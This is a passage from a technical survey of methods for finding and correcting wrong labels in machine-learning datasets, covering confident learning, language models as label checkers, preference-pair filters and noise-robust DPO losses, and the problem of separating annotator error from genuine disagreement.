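| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 173 | 552 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 1,000 | 732 | 302 | 430 |

Not all of the rejected labels are wrong. For 76% of the rejected IMDB labels, no answer won a majority among the five workers. IMDB labels come from the star ratings that the reviewers gave, so a split among the workers shows that a review is hard to interpret, not that the reviewer misreported their opinion of the film.

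Experts then reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, both flagged and unflagged. They found problems with 41.4% of the flagged labels and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. Because confident learning had flagged only about 11% of the images, those rates imply that it caught roughly a quarter of the problem labels. Many of the missed images contained two objects, each with a valid label. The team raised its estimate of ImageNet's label error rate from 6% to nearly 20%.

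Correcting the flagged labels barely changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But the ranking nearly reversed on only the images whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, the best model on the original labels, fell to 29th, while ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the annotators' systematic mistakes. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of test images with corrected labels rose from about 3% to 9%.

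The way images were selected may explain part of the reversal. ResNet-50's predictions determined which images were flagged, and the corrected labels were the ones it had predicted. Models that make similar predictions therefore had an advantage on those images, and ResNet-50 rose from 20th to second.

### Language models as label checkers

A language model can judge a label without training on the dataset. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) combined the answers of four language models to check labels of factual consistency, such as whether a summary matches its source. They tested 160 items from each of four datasets. Where the models disagreed with a label, two authors relabelled the item without seeing the original label or the models' answer. Precision is the share of labels found to be wrong divided by the share the models disagreed with.

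| Dataset | Models disagreed | Label wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact checks | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Precision rose to over two-thirds when the models were more than 95% confident. Recall is unknown because nobody rechecked the labels that the models did not flag. The experts also found the task hard, agreeing on 76% of items before discussing their differences.

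The corrections raised GPT-4's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.93. Some of this improvement is built into the method, because the corrections changed only labels that differed from the combined models' predictions, and every change moved a label towards those predictions. The training results have less of this problem because they include a comparison with random changes. Removing or flipping labels that differed from the models' high-confidence predictions improved smaller classifiers by up to 4%, while changing random labels did not improve them.

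Measuring recall requires reviewing the whole dataset. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. About 42% of the reviewed translations from each were wrong. Gemma 4, a language model from Google, then classified each translation as correct, incorrect or uncertain. It marked only about 3% of the correct FOLIO translations as incorrect.

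About half of the items in both datasets passed as correct, and more than 97% of those were correct. This implies that the other half contained roughly 95% of the errors (recall) and that roughly 80% of its items were wrong (precision). At the same detection and false-alarm rates, precision would be only about 25% on a dataset with 5% wrong labels. The model's rewrites made up to 5% of the translations wrong in a third dataset that had no errors.

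In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) ran five copies of a language model on patient notes to recalculate clinical scores, and accepted a new score if at least four agreed. They estimate that at least 27% of the original labels were wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. Physicians recalculated 50 scores and agreed with the new labels 74% of the time and the original ones 20% of the time. The team chose those 50 from the largest disagreements, so the 74% and 20% figures don't apply to the whole dataset. GPT-4 had helped to produce the original labels, so many of the mistakes came from another model.

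Where formal rules exist, they can find errors that a language model misses. In *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), experts reviewed mathematical statements that people had marked correct but a numerical check had flagged. All 41 in one dataset had real defects, as did 8 of 12 in another, and a language model had missed many of them. A calculation can't test subjective judgements, such as whether a joke is offensive.

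In *EVADE*, which covers tasks with several valid answers, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had language models write reasons for each possible label and then score them. A label counts as an error if all its reasons score below a threshold. They tested this on 500 pairs of sentences from VariErr, a dataset in which annotators reviewed their own reasons. Three of the four models wrote reasons for all three possible labels on every pair, whereas human annotators gave reasons for 1.76 labels on average. Models gave higher scores when they saw one reason at a time than when they could compare several. Raising the threshold to about 0.8 generally brought the remaining labels closer to the choices of 100 crowdworkers, but going higher removed valid labels.

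A language model's disagreement with a label is also weaker evidence of an error when the label came from a specialist than when it came from a crowdworker. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) found that the models it tested fell short of human experts across five specialised datasets. On subjective tasks, *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models' biases keep them from accommodating different perspectives. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but a model that predicts the majority's opinion more accurately will still disagree with annotators in the minority.

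### When a correct label is surprising

All these methods except influence on a trusted set measure how surprising a label is, given the rest of the data or what a language model learned elsewhere. Wrong labels are surprising, but so are correct labels on rare items. The false alarms in the 2021 audit included a photograph of part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside an aeroplane's cockpit. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the errors that confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 with labels from many people, and found that they did not match the errors people recognised.

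Removing rare items can also make a model worse. Feldman and Zhang (2020) identified images that a network could label correctly only by memorising them. Leaving these images out of training reduced accuracy more than leaving out the same number at random, even though some of the memorised images had wrong labels.

Minority opinions cause a harder problem, because they can concern ordinary items. Suppose 90% of annotators find a certain kind of joke harmless, 10% find it toxic, and everyone misclicks 2% of the time. Each joke gets one label. About 11.6% of the labels will be "toxic": 9.8% sincere judgements and 1.8% misclicks. If a cleaner flags all the "toxic" labels, about 84% of them will be sincere.

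A stricter threshold would not help separate sincere labels from slips, because both fall on the same kind of joke and so on average get the same predicted probabilities, training records and neighbours. When someone in the minority misclicks, nothing flags the resulting "harmless" label.

### Reviewing what the model flags

People usually review flagged labels before anyone changes them. Even an imprecise detector can save work by putting the most likely errors first. In simulations by Brunello and colleagues, a reviewer brought FOLIO to 90% accuracy after checking 20% of the items, compared with 76% in random order. For MALLS, checking 5% was enough. However, the simulated reviewer never made a mistake, and part of the saving came from accepting the model's rewrites of items that nobody had checked. Skipping review and training only on the items that pass would halve the dataset and, the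 team warns, might discard the hardest items.

Review works better when reviewers cannot defer to an existing answer. In most cases, Ye and colleagues hid both the old and new scores from the physicians. Reviewers also need a way to record that an item has more than one valid label. In the full review of MALLS, 51% of the sentences had several defensible translations, and a choice between "correct" and "incorrect" would have hidden this. Checking a random sample of unflagged items is the only way to find out what the detector misses.

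But even careful reviewers can repeat the majority's judgement. Gruber and colleagues observe that methods for collecting more labels on doubtful items generally treat disagreement as error. For the jokes above, the audit's rule would keep a sincere "toxic" label only if at least three of five reviewers also chose "toxic". If one person in ten holds that view, a random panel of five will seldom include three who do. The rule would therefore reject nearly every minority judgement, even though it can catch the classifier's mistakes about rare photographs. It would be fairer to show the joke again to the annotator who labelled it.

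## Cleaning preference pairs for language models

Rechecking a preference pair by hand means comparing two answers that are often both acceptable or both poor. Most cleaning software instead scores the two answers with other models and flags the pair if the rejected answer scores higher.

For Anthropic-HH, crowdworkers talked to three of Anthropic's early models and picked the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. In one example, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the annotator chose an answer that suggested talking with the dog to find out what it needs over one that suggested a large dog bed and some toys.

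### How the filters work

When a language model is the judge, the program has it score both answers, for example from 1 to 10. If the dog bed gets 8 and the talk with the dog gets 2, the program flags the label. Judges can favour an answer because of its position, so the program shuffles the order of the answers.

A reward model gives a finer measure, the reward gap:

$$\text{gap} = r(x, \text{chosen}) - r(x, \text{rejected})$$

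Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of −2.1 means that the recorded choice had an 11% chance of being preferred. The usual version of this filter trains several reward models on the dataset being cleaned, averages their gaps for each pair, and flags a fixed percentage of pairs, starting with the lowest averages. These reward models may have learned the dataset's mistakes.

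A committee filter uses reward models that other developers trained on other data. Each model votes against a label if it gives the rejected answer a higher reward than the chosen one. The filter can flag a pair when a majority of the models vote against its label, or only when all of them do.

Other filters never check which answer won. In one, a tagging model lists the topics and tasks in each prompt, and the program keeps prompts with many tags (complexity) or with tags that it has not yet covered (diversity). Another uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model:

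$$\text{PPL}(s) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \ln p(s_i \mid s_1 \dots s_{i-1})\right)$$

The text $s$ has $t$ tokens (words or parts of words). A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about each token, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The instruction-following difficulty score divides an answer's perplexity after the prompt by its perplexity without the prompt. If these are 12 and 20, the score is 0.6. A score above 1 means the prompt makes the answer harder to predict, which suggests the answer has little to do with the prompt. A variant compares the scores of the chosen and rejected answers and flags pairs with the smallest difference.

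### A committee's disagreements with Anthropic-HH

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels in Anthropic-HH with the scores of eight reward models. For 7.1% of pairs, none of the models agreed with the label, and for another 18.7%, between one and three did. Together these pairs make up over a quarter of the dataset, with a larger share in the harmlessness part (39%) than in the helpfulness part (21%).

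The researchers then took 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement and had three new annotators judge every pair. Unlike the original crowdworkers, these annotators could mark both answers as good or both as bad, and they explained their choices. The researchers used the explanations to identify six sources of unreliability and worked out how common each was in three groups of problem pairs.

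| Source | No reward model agreed with the label | Both answers bad | New annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good answer | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both answers harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both answers false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

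Subjective questions, criteria or thresholds accounted for 94% of the disagreements among the new annotators. Mislabelling was common only where all eight reward models' rankings contradicted the label. The 64% figure for that group covers only pairs whose label most of the new annotators also rejected, and it is based on at most 40 pairs.

Yeh and colleagues built a cleaning rule from these results. It flips a label when all eight reward models score the other response higher, removes the harmlessness pairs with low agreement, and keeps the rest, including most of the subjective ones. Flipping the dog label is probably right, but the rule treats all pairs with the same level of agreement alike, so it also flips some labels that were matters of opinion.

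They trained one model on the cleaned pairs and another on the original pairs, then had GPT-4o compare their answers to 100 prompts. The model trained on cleaned pairs won or tied 77% of the time. It also predicted 83% of the preferences in its test set, while the other model predicted 72%. But each model apparently had its own test set, and the rule had already removed or flipped the hardest pairs in the test set for the model trained on cleaned pairs.

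### PrefCleanBench

The same research group later compared the main filters. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, introduced PrefCleanBench, a benchmark covering 13 versions of them. They tested these on Anthropic-HH and three other datasets:

- UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rather than people scored the answers.
- PKU-SafeRLHF, which has harmful prompts and labels from people and AI models.
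- The preference version of HelpSteer2, from which Nvidia had already dropped the items with widely spread ratings.

For each filter and dataset, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the chosen answers, then trained it with DPO on the cleaned pairs. A separate reward model scored the trained model's answers to test prompts. The table gives the average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

| Filter | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
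|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o as judge, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Unanimous committee, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Unanimous committee, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
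| Committee majority, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Prompt complexity | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
| Prompt diversity | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |
| Difficulty score, remove | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
| Difficulty gap, remove | 5.817 | 3.992 | 7.105 | 6.750 |
| Difficulty gap, flip | 5.327 | 4.065 | 5.228 | 5.496 |

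Removing the pairs that most of the six reward models voted against gave the best score on every dataset. On Anthropic-HH, it raised the score from 6.001 to 7.287. But cleaning lowered the score in 30 of the 52 combinations of filter and dataset, including ten of the 13 on UltraFeedback.

Removing flagged pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons, and flipping beat no cleaning in only three. Yeh and Li looked at 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Flipping the label does not help when both answers are generic, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

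Flipping may work better after a second check confirms the error. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used an automatic score to flag suspicious pairs in Anthropic-HH and sent them to a second model, the arbitrator. The most effective cleaning flipped 2,890 pairs that the arbitrator confirmed as inverted and deleted 974 in which both answers were faulty. A model trained on the resulting data predicted test preferences about 0.6% more accurately than one trained on the uncleaned data. Cleaning without the arbitrator deleted 8,344 pairs, including 4,969 that the arbitrator would have cleared, and still produced most of the gain.

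Those 2,890 inversions are 1.8% of the dataset, far below the share of labels that Yeh and colleagues' committee disagreed with. The true share could be higher, because only flagged pairs went to the arbitrator. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that Cleanlab, a program for confident learning, flagged 6.1% of UltraFeedback and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. These methods measure different things, and none of the figures is an established error rate.

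### How much to remove

Yeh and Li also varied the share of pairs removed by the reward-gap filter.

| Share removed | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| 10% | 6.143 | 3.992 | 5.998 | 5.657 |
| 20% | 5.931 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| 30% | 6.333 | 3.842 | 5.884 | 6.401 |
| 40% | 6.057 | 3.731 | 5.870 | 6.544 |

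Yeh and Li conclude that removing 20% to 30% of pairs works best and note that this matches earlier estimates of the noise in Anthropic-HH. Their scores provide little support for this conclusion. On UltraFeedback, the score fell each time more pairs were removed, and on Anthropic-HH the scores rose and fell with no clear pattern. They ran the same test with the difficulty gap. Across both filters and all four datasets, the highest reward came at 20% or 30% in only three of eight cases.

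Majority-vote removal helped more consistently across training methods than across base models. With eight training methods, including DPO, on four datasets, it raised the reward in 30 of 32 cases. One exception was a large drop, from 6.920 to 4.305, with CPO on HelpSteer2. With DPO on four other base models, it lowered the reward in five of 16 cases, all on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. It helped every model on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF.

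### Weak points in the benchmark

The benchmark's second measure is the win-tie rate, the share of 200 prompts on which GPT-4o rated the answer from the model trained on cleaned data at least as high as the answer from the model trained on uncleaned data. Ties count as successes, so two equally good models can both score above 50%. If they tie on 30% of prompts, for example, each has a win-tie rate of 65%. The rate was above 50% in 45 of the 52 combinations, although the average reward rose in only 22. In the CPO case above, the win-tie rate was 70.5% although the reward fell by more than a third.

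For the reward-gap and difficulty filters, Yeh and Li tried removing or flipping 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of pairs and reported the share that did best. Picking the best of four noisy results makes a filter look better than it is. If the filter had no effect and the noise followed a bell curve, the best of four would average about one standard deviation too high. The committee has no share to tune, so this bias doesn't explain its lead.

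The scores have no error bars either, and one result suggests that chance affects them a lot. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs whose labels conflicted with all six reward models cut the score from 6.318 to 3.273. Removing all pairs whose labels conflicted with a majority of the models, which include the pairs in the first group, raised it from 6.318 to 8.478. Removing only the first group might be harmful even though removing the larger group helps, but an unlucky training run seems at least as likely.

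A bigger worry is that a reward model scores the trained model's answers. If reward models all tend to score long, polite answers higher, a committee of them will remove pairs where the annotator preferred a blunt one. The trained model will then write longer and politer answers, and another reward model will score them highly whether or not people like them. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two more reward models, and majority-vote removal still beat no cleaning in seven of eight cases. The exception was on UltraFeedback, where one of these reward models ranked the uncleaned data above all 13 filters. But the two added models may also favor long, polite answers, and one comes from the same developer as a committee member.

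The researchers similarly use GPT-4o, with the same prompt, both as one of the filters and as the judge for the win-tie rate. They compared its judgements with human ones for 50 prompts and describe the agreement as high, but do not report the kappa.

Finally, nobody knows which of the flagged pairs were wrong. Yeh and Li say this too, and add that such filters could remove minority viewpoints. A higher score is weak evidence that a filter found wrong labels. The prompt-complexity filter doesn't check labels and keeps only 6,000 prompts, yet it raised the score on Anthropic-HH, which has 160,800 training pairs, by 0.72. Some of the other filters' gains could likewise come from better prompts or a smaller dataset. The benchmark does not include a run with the same number of pairs removed at random, which would have helped show whether they do.

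### When committee members share mistakes

Yeh and Li attribute the majority vote's success to the diversity of its judges. How much several judges add depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each of six reward models misjudges a good pair 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least four are wrong is

$$\binom{6}{4}0.3^4 \cdot 0.7^2 + \binom{6}{5}0.3^5 \cdot 0.7 + 0.3^6 \approx 0.07$$

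The majority then rejects about 7% of good pairs. If all six models make the same mistakes, it rejects 30%, the same as one model alone.

Suppose a dataset of 10,000 pairs has 1,000 wrong labels, and each model detects a wrong label 70% of the time. A committee whose models make independent errors flags about 744 wrong labels and 634 right ones, a precision of 54%. If the models all make the same errors, the committee flags 700 wrong labels and 2,700 right ones, and its precision falls to 21%.

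Real committees fall in between. For example, every model might misjudge the same fifth of the pairs, perhaps because the better answers in those pairs are unusually short, while each model independently misjudges 12.5% of the remaining pairs. Each model is still wrong 30% of the time, and the majority is wrong about 20% of the time.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this overlap for language models acting as judges. They summarise it as the number of independent judges that a panel of $n$ is worth:

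$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right on 91% to 93% of test pairs, but their remaining errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were worth 1.4. (The invented committee in the last paragraph has a correlation of 0.58.)

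On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, these frontier judges matched the dataset's label 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote matched it 68% of the time. A shared "error" here could also mean that the label is wrong, or that people disagree about the pair.

Two other papers from 2026 also found limited gains from combining judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth about two independent ones on preference pairs. Weighting them with Dawid-Skene closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was 89.61% accurate, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model.

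Researchers chose all six committee members in PrefCleanBench for their high scores on one leaderboard. Judging by the models' names, three come from Google's Gemma 2 series and three from Meta's Llama 3 series. A more varied committee might share fewer errors, but Hossain and colleagues found on one of their datasets that judges from the same family shared no more errors than judges from different families. Mixing strong and weak models reduced shared errors more. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find the shared errors. Disagreement within the committee can't reveal an error that every member makes, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out.

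### Losses that tolerate flipped labels

Instead of looking for wrong pairs, a developer can keep them all and change the training loss. In DPO, the lead of the chosen answer over the rejected one is

$$z = \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_0(\text{chosen})} - \ln\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_0(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is its probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss $L$ is $-\ln \text{logistic}(z)$, the same as for a reward model.

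Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that some process has flipped each label with the same known probability $e$, which is below one half. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{pair}) - e\,L(\text{flipped pair})}{1-2e}$$

Let $L$ be the loss on the correctly labelled pair and $L'$ the loss on the same pair with the answers swapped. The dataset has the correct label with probability $1-e$, in which case the numerator is $(1-e)L - eL'$. It has the flipped label with probability $e$, and the numerator is then $(1-e)L' - eL$. When we average the two cases, the $L'$ terms cancel, leaving $[(1-e)^2 - e^2]L = (1-2e)L$. Dividing by $1-2e$ gives $L$, the loss on clean data.

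An earlier method, conservative DPO, adds the two losses instead: $(1-e)L(\text{pair}) + eL(\text{flipped pair})$. This is the same as training on a soft label of $1-e$. The table compares the three methods for a model that gives the better answer a lead of 2, when 20% of labels are flipped.

| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.53 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.53 | 1.73 | 0.77 |
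| Robust DPO | −0.54 | 2.79 | 0.13 |

Only robust DPO recovers the clean value of 0.13, but its losses vary more from pair to pair, so it needs more data for the errors to cancel. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the error that grows with $1/(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the flip rate, and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. By that bound, robust DPO needs about 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%, to reach the same guarantee as with clean data.

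The larger problem for human judgements is that the loss treats a fixed share of disagreement as noise. In the pet example, three of the four annotators preferred the refusal. If a developer sets $e$ to 0.25, robust DPO treats these labels as a unanimous preference for the refusal with a quarter of the labels flipped. Training then increases the refusal's lead without limit, and Dana's opinion has no effect even though it stays in the data.

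Robust DPO also did poorly on the uncleaned datasets in PrefCleanBench. It scored 4.240 on Anthropic-HH, against 6.001 for ordinary DPO, and scored lower on the other three datasets too. A different flip rate might have worked better, but the result is a reason to doubt that the labels in these datasets are wrong in the way the loss assumes.

### Estimating which pairs are flipped

Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, try to find the individual flips. Their method, PerpCorrect, relies on a model that has learned people's preferences finding the better answer less surprising:

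1. Train a copy of the model on about 50 pairs whose labels are known to be right.
2. For every other pair, subtract the log-perplexity of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one.
3. Fit two bell curves to these differences, one for correct labels and one for flipped labels.
4. Add the pairs at the two extremes to the training set, after flipping those that look wrong, and repeat from step 1.
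5. Flip every label beyond the point where the curves cross.

Kong and colleagues tested this by flipping labels at random. The table gives their main measure, reward accuracy, in per cent. They used Llama 2 7B for Golden HH, a version of Anthropic-HH, and the smaller phi-2 for OASST1, a set of volunteer-written conversations.

| Method | Golden HH, 10% flipped | Golden HH, 40% flipped | OASST1, 10% flipped | OASST1, 40% flipped |
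|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.5 | 53.2 | 66.9 | 52.4 |
| Conservative DPO | 96.0 | 65.6 | 67.3 | 49.2 |
| Robust DPO | 96.7 | 90.5 | 64.0 | 45.2 |
| PerpCorrect, then DPO | 97.5 | 94.9 | 71.3 | 68.5 |

PerpCorrect did best in each case, and robust DPO was worse than ordinary DPO on OASST1. With 10 trusted pairs instead of 50, accuracy on Golden HH at 40% flips fell from 95.4% to 81.4%. The trusted pairs also determine whose preferences count as correct. If none of the people who labelled the 50 pairs would have agreed with Dana, PerpCorrect may well flip labels like hers.

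Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability for each pair. Their flipping-aware DPO predicts this probability, $e_x$, from the lengths of the answers, their perplexities and the model's own rewards, and uses the loss

$$-\ln\left[(1-e_x)\,p + e_x(1-p)\right]$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the recorded choice. If $e_x$ is 0, this is ordinary DPO. At 0.5 the loss is the same whatever the model predicts, so the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 the training favours the rejected answer. The program alternates between updating the flip probabilities and updating the language model.

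With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, a small model trained this way correctly predicted 70.8% of test preferences, compared with 51.9% for DPO and 54.1% for the next best method. With no added flips, the new method scored 73.1% and DPO 68.2%, though DPO's written answers did slightly better in a comparison by another language model.

However, the test suited the method, because Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip using a formula based on the same kinds of features that the method uses. They limited the method to answer lengths in these tests, but lengths alone predicted the flips well. Accuracy was higher with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%, presumably because more flips made the formula easier to learn.

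Real disagreement can also be related to answer length, as Zhang and colleagues found in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. If annotators disagree about whether a much longer answer is better, a large difference in length will predict labels to which the model gave a low probability, and flipping-aware DPO could treat those labels as flips.

Tests of newer methods still rely on artificial errors. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports results with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels deliberately flipped, and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) swaps answers at random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) adds a test in which the flips depend on length. Its method gives less weight to some pairs, but the paper warns against reading those weights as estimates of data quality. With artificial errors, researchers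 know which labels are wrong and can measure how well a method undoes the flips. However, random or formula-based flips may be quite unlike annotators' mistakes, and they are certainly unlike labels that reflect an annotator's opinion.

### How developers filter

Developers can do some of this filtering with information from the annotators themselves. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's annotators graded how much better the chosen answer was. Meta trained on the pairs graded "better" or "significantly better" and discarded the closer ones. Nvidia's rule for HelpSteer2-Preference instead compares several annotators' ratings. Both rules remove many close calls without using a reward model to check the annotators' choices. Annotators are likely to make mistakes on these pairs, but taste also matters most there.

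Yeh and colleagues write that earlier work from OpenAI and Meta focused on preventing bad labels by choosing reliable annotators and giving them clear guidelines, such as which criterion takes priority. They argue that this can't help an annotator who has to choose between two bad answers, and suggest adding a "both are bad" option. They also suggest asking annotators to recheck a label when every reward model scores the other answer higher. This would let the annotator in the dog example correct a slip or explain the choice. Annotators would have to recheck about 7% of pairs.

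### Preference data that goes out of date

A preference label can be right when the annotator gives it and become outdated later, for instance because the facts change. In August 2022, an annotator comparing two answers about who reigned in the United Kingdom would rightly have chosen "Elizabeth II" over "Charles III", but a month later "Charles III" was the better answer. A committee of newer reward models might flag this pair, and flipping its label would be correct unless the prompt gave a date.

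These filters have more trouble with a change in guidelines. Suppose a company first tells annotators to prefer a refusal whenever a user asks about drug doses, and later tells them to prefer accurate information with a warning. The dataset has 9,000 pairs from before the change and 500 from after it. A reward model trained on all the pairs learns to favour refusals, so the 500 new pairs have the smallest reward gaps. A filter that removes the tenth of the data with the smallest gaps would delete most of the labels that follow the current policy and keep the outdated ones.

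Pairs also become less useful as models improve. Many pairs in Anthropic-HH compare two weak answers that a current model would never write. The label may still be right, but a reward model learns little from it about how to choose between two good answers. Meta's Llama 3 paper describes a partial solution. In each round of training, Meta used all its preference data for the reward model but only the latest batches for DPO, so the pairs that directly trained the language model came from its more recent versions.

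Labels can fail in a similar way when a developer reuses them for a new purpose. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to search 92,840 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic-HH for those with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. Only 11.8% qualified. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82% of the chosen answers were unsafe, because the annotators had marked the safer of two answers and often neither was safe. In the Anthropic-HH pairs, 87% of the rejected answers were safe, because an answer could be rejected for being less helpful. The annotators had answered the question they were asked, and flipping their labels would not have produced the pairs needed for the new purpose.

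A developer who stores the date, the guideline version and the names of the models that wrote the answers can find the affected pairs directly. Without those details, the best check is probably to have annotators relabel a random sample of old pairs under the current guidelines and count how many labels change. Some will change because the annotators are inconsistent, so the sample should include recent pairs for comparison.

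## Telling error from real difference between annotators

Suppose a dataset has one label for each of many similar preference pairs, and 60% of the labels favour the longer answer, A, over the shorter one, B. This could happen in two ways. In world 1, everyone prefers A, but people record the wrong answer 40% of the time. In world 2, nobody makes mistakes, and 60% of people prefer A while 40% prefer B.

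Adding a second annotator does not help distinguish error from real difference, because the chance that two people choose the same answer is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 in either case. Asking the same person twice does help, provided that the person's errors are independent.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels favouring A | 60% | 60% |
| Two people give the same label | 52% | 52% |
| One person gives the same label twice | 52% | 100% |

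In world 1, a majority vote recovers what everybody wanted. In world 2, it deletes the opinion of 40% of the population.

Most real datasets are probably a mixture. If each person has a fixed preference and records the opposite with probability $e$, her self-consistency $s$ (how often her two answers match) and the share $p$ of labels favouring A are

$$s = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad p = q(1-e) + (1-q)e$$

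where $q$ is the share of people who really prefer A. Solving for the unknowns gives

$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2s-1}}{2}, \qquad q = \frac{p-e}{1-2e}$$

The ten people mentioned earlier who repeated their comparisons after three days agreed with their earlier choices 68% of the time, which corresponds to an $e$ of 20%. If 60% of the labels in a dataset with this $e$ favour A, about 67% of people prefer A. The errors make opinion look more evenly divided than it is, but about a third of people still prefer B.

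### Asking the same person again

Few projects collect the labels needed for this calculation. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on language processing and found that it rarely reports annotators' self-consistency.

In the most detailed study here, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. In the larger of two experiments, participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, in a shuffled layout that made them harder to recognise. The analysis covers the 52 people who answered at least half of the questions.

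For each repeated pair, a participant's stability is the share of times she chose the patient she chose more often.

| Pair | Choices for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Contested pair 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Contested pair 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Contested pair 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

On the second contested pair, two different people would agree about half the time. Participants' average stability over 20 answers was 86%. If they had all been guessing, it would have been about 59%, because the measure counts whichever patient each participant chose more often. Given how much stability varied between participants, two answers from the same person would match about 80% of the time. These results are much closer to world 2 than to world 1.

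Misclicks explain little of the remaining inconsistency. After each choice, a window asked participants to confirm it, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Haste does not explain it either. On the second contested pair, answers that departed from a participant's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, and her usual answers took 9.1. (The researchers removed answers with extreme response times before the analysis. Since inconsistent answers tended to be slow, this outlier removal may have made people look slightly more stable than they were.)

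A better explanation for the unstable answers is that some choices were close. Boerstler and colleagues used all of a person's choices to estimate how much weight she gave to each feature. On the contested pairs, her answers were less stable the closer the two patients scored under those weights. This inconsistency is not a difference between annotators, and it may not be an error either, because a person who finds two options almost equal might accept either label on careful review.

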